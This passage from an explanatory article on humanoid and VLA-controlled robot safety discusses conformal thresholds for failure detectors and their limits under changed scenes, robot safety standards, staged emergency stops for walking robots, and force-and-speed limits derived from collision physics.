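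The proof is a counting argument. Suppose one new successful run is added to the 99. If it comes from the same conditions, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of places 96 to 100, which has a probability of 5%. The method doesn't require knowing how the scores are distributed, so it avoids even the mild assumption behind the spine robot's safety margin.

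Guaranteeing a false-alarm rate of at most 5% requires at least 19 successful runs. With n = 10, k would be 10.45, rounded up to 11, and there is no 11th score. Römer and colleagues had ten successful runs for each of their real tasks, which could support a guarantee of 10% but not of 5%. The guarantee also holds only on average over all the sets of runs that the researchers might have recorded, so one particular set of 99 could easily give a true false-alarm rate of 3% or 7%.

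If the new run comes from different conditions, the counting argument fails. Suppose the highest scores of successful runs follow a normal distribution with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, which puts the threshold at about 13.3. The robot then moves to a room with different lighting, where it still succeeds but every score is 2 points higher. In that room, 26% of successful runs set off the alarm. The calculation contains no error, but the robot cannot detect that the guarantee no longer holds.

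In *SAFE*, false alarms exceeded the promised rate on three of five benchmarks because the researchers set the threshold on familiar tasks and tested it on new ones. Römer and colleagues had the same problem. The next table gives their results, averaged over three simulated and two real tasks and over promised limits between 1% and 10%.

| FIPER's rule for an alarm | Failures detected | False alarms in successful runs | Average alarm time |
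|---|---|---|---|
| Both signals high, threshold with a promise | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Both signals high, threshold without one | 91% | 35% | 30% |
| Either signal high, threshold without one | 100% | 95% | 2% |

Even with the conformal threshold, false alarms occurred in 16% of successful runs. Römer and colleagues attribute this to the changed scenes in their tests, and suspect that using the same runs to train the detector and set its threshold raised the rate further. The real-robot results given earlier come from the threshold without a guarantee, which they preferred because it warns sooner.

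SAFECAST addresses this by including changed scenes among the runs used to set the threshold. This makes the threshold more realistic, but any guarantee would then apply only to that mixture of scenes. If a tenth of the runs had poor lighting, the overall alarm rate could be 5% even if half of the poorly lit runs set off the alarm.

The guarantee also does not limit missed failures, because the calculation uses only successful runs. A detector that outputs random numbers could meet the guarantee by raising a false alarm in 5% of successful runs, but it would miss 95% of failures.

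To limit missed failures, researchers would have to apply the same method to failed runs and set the threshold low enough that at most 5% of them stay below it. They would need at least 19 failures that resemble future ones. Failures are easy to collect in a simulator but expensive to collect with real crockery, and the collection cannot include kinds of failure that have not happened yet. If successful and failed runs have similar scores, no single threshold can keep both error rates below 5%.

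### Standards for arms, helpers and robots that balance

The standards for robots predate VLA models and classify robots by physical form and workplace. None of them sets a minimum success rate for models in changed scenes.

| Document | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218-1 and 10218-2 (2025) | Industrial robots and their installation | Hazards from a robot that moves around |
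| ISO 13482 | Personal care robots, such as helpers in the home | Industrial workplaces |
| ISO 25785-1 (draft) | Industrial robots that must balance actively | Homes and public places |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Machinery sold in the EU from January 2027 | Detailed technical limits, which it leaves to standards |

ISO (2025) published the current edition of ISO 10218-1 in February 2025. According to a reader's comment on The Robot Report, the previous edition excluded robots on mobile platforms altogether, while the new one excludes only the hazards of their mobility. If so, the standard covers a humanoid's arms but not its legs. The British standards body BSI says that no ISO standard covered industrial robots that have to balance, since the standard for driverless trucks excludes them as well.

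ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill this gap for robots with legs, wheels or other means of moving. ISO lists it as a committee draft, an early stage at which the contents can still change. Novanta, a supplier that belongs to the working group, reports in *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* that work began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable. The standard is therefore unlikely to appear before mid-2028. The German standards body DIN lists a planned European version, which will not cover certain uses, such as working in extreme climates or carrying molten metal.

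The EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, and its Machinery Regulation takes effect about a year and a half before they do. Under the regulation, a machine with "self-evolving" behaviour must not act beyond its defined task and movement space. An independent body must assess any safety component that uses machine learning and has such behaviour. It is debatable whether "self-evolving" includes a network that stops learning before the sale. Manufacturers can avoid much of this question by leaving safety functions to simple components that do not learn.

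### Why a walking robot falls when the power goes off

The classic way to make an industrial robot safe is to cut the power to its motors. Brakes then hold the joints, and an arm bolted to the floor stays where it is. IEEE (2025), the engineering association, notes that most robot standards assume machines that are fixed or stand stably by themselves.

A walking robot is different because it is falling forwards for part of every step and catches itself with the next foot. In a simple model, a robot whose centre of mass is at height h and moves at speed v can come to rest only if it places a foot

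d = v·√(h/g)

ahead of its centre of mass, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 0.8 metres per second, with h = 0.9 metres, d is 24 cm. To stop, the robot needs another step, and it needs power to take it. If the motors lose power first, the knees buckle, or the brakes lock the joints and the robot topples like a post. The top of a stiff post 1.7 metres tall hits the ground at √(3 × 9.81 × 1.7), or about 7 metres per second.

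An emergency stop for a legged robot should have several stages. The arms stop immediately, the legs take any steps needed for balance, the robot kneels or sits down, and then the power goes off. When a failure detector raises an alarm, it may be enough to stop the task and keep the robot standing. Kneeling depends on the battery, the motors and the balance software, and a fault in one of them may have caused the emergency. Manufacturers can add a backup controller, but they should also assume that the robot will sometimes fall, and keep people further away than it can reach when it falls.

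### Limits that hold whatever the model does

A robot can limit its force and speed without understanding the scene. Sensors in the joints measure how fast the arm is moving, and a separate controller slows or stops it at a fixed limit. These limits still apply if the VLA model has confused the soup with the sauce or somebody has moved the camera.

The speed limit can follow from the force that a person may safely experience. In a simple model, the body acts as a spring of stiffness k, and all the energy of the collision goes into compressing it. The highest force is then

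F = v·√(μk), where μ = m₁m₂/(m₁ + m₂),

v is the speed of impact, and m₁ and m₂ are the moving masses of the robot and the body part. Take 10 kg for the arm, 40 kg for the chest and a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre, so that μ is 8 kg. If the force must not exceed 280 newtons, the arm may move at up to 0.63 metres per second. With a 5 kg load in the gripper, the limit falls to 0.54. The falling robot's head would hit somebody at up to eleven times the first speed, so a speed limit for the arms does not make a humanoid safe.

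Such a limit is a much stronger basis for a safety case than a detector is. Engineers can calculate how often the limit's sensors and circuits will fail, and a typical requirement for robots allows less than one dangerous failure in a million hours. The detectors have been tested in a few dozen or a few hundred runs, and their error rates are often above 10%. A control barrier function, like the one in the suturing robot, is somewhere in between. Its mathematics does not depend on the model, but it requires the person's position, which usually comes from a camera.

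Fixed limits make a robot slower. An arm that never exceeds 0.63 metres per second will be slow at clearing a table, and a manufacturer will want to let it move faster when nobody is near. If a laser scanner with a fixed safety zone controls when the arm speeds up, the limit still does not depend on the VLA model. But if the arm relies on the model to detect people, its safety again depends on how well the model works in a new room.

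Limits on force and speed also protect people only from collisions with blunt objects. At 0.63 metres per second, a knife in the gripper can still cause a deep wound, and a pan of boiling water can scald somebody at any speed. A home robot could stay within every limit and still hand over the wrong medicine bottle, because it was standing where the right one usually is. For these hazards, developers have to restrict what the robot may handle or add a check that does not rely on the model, such as scanning a barcode on the bottle.
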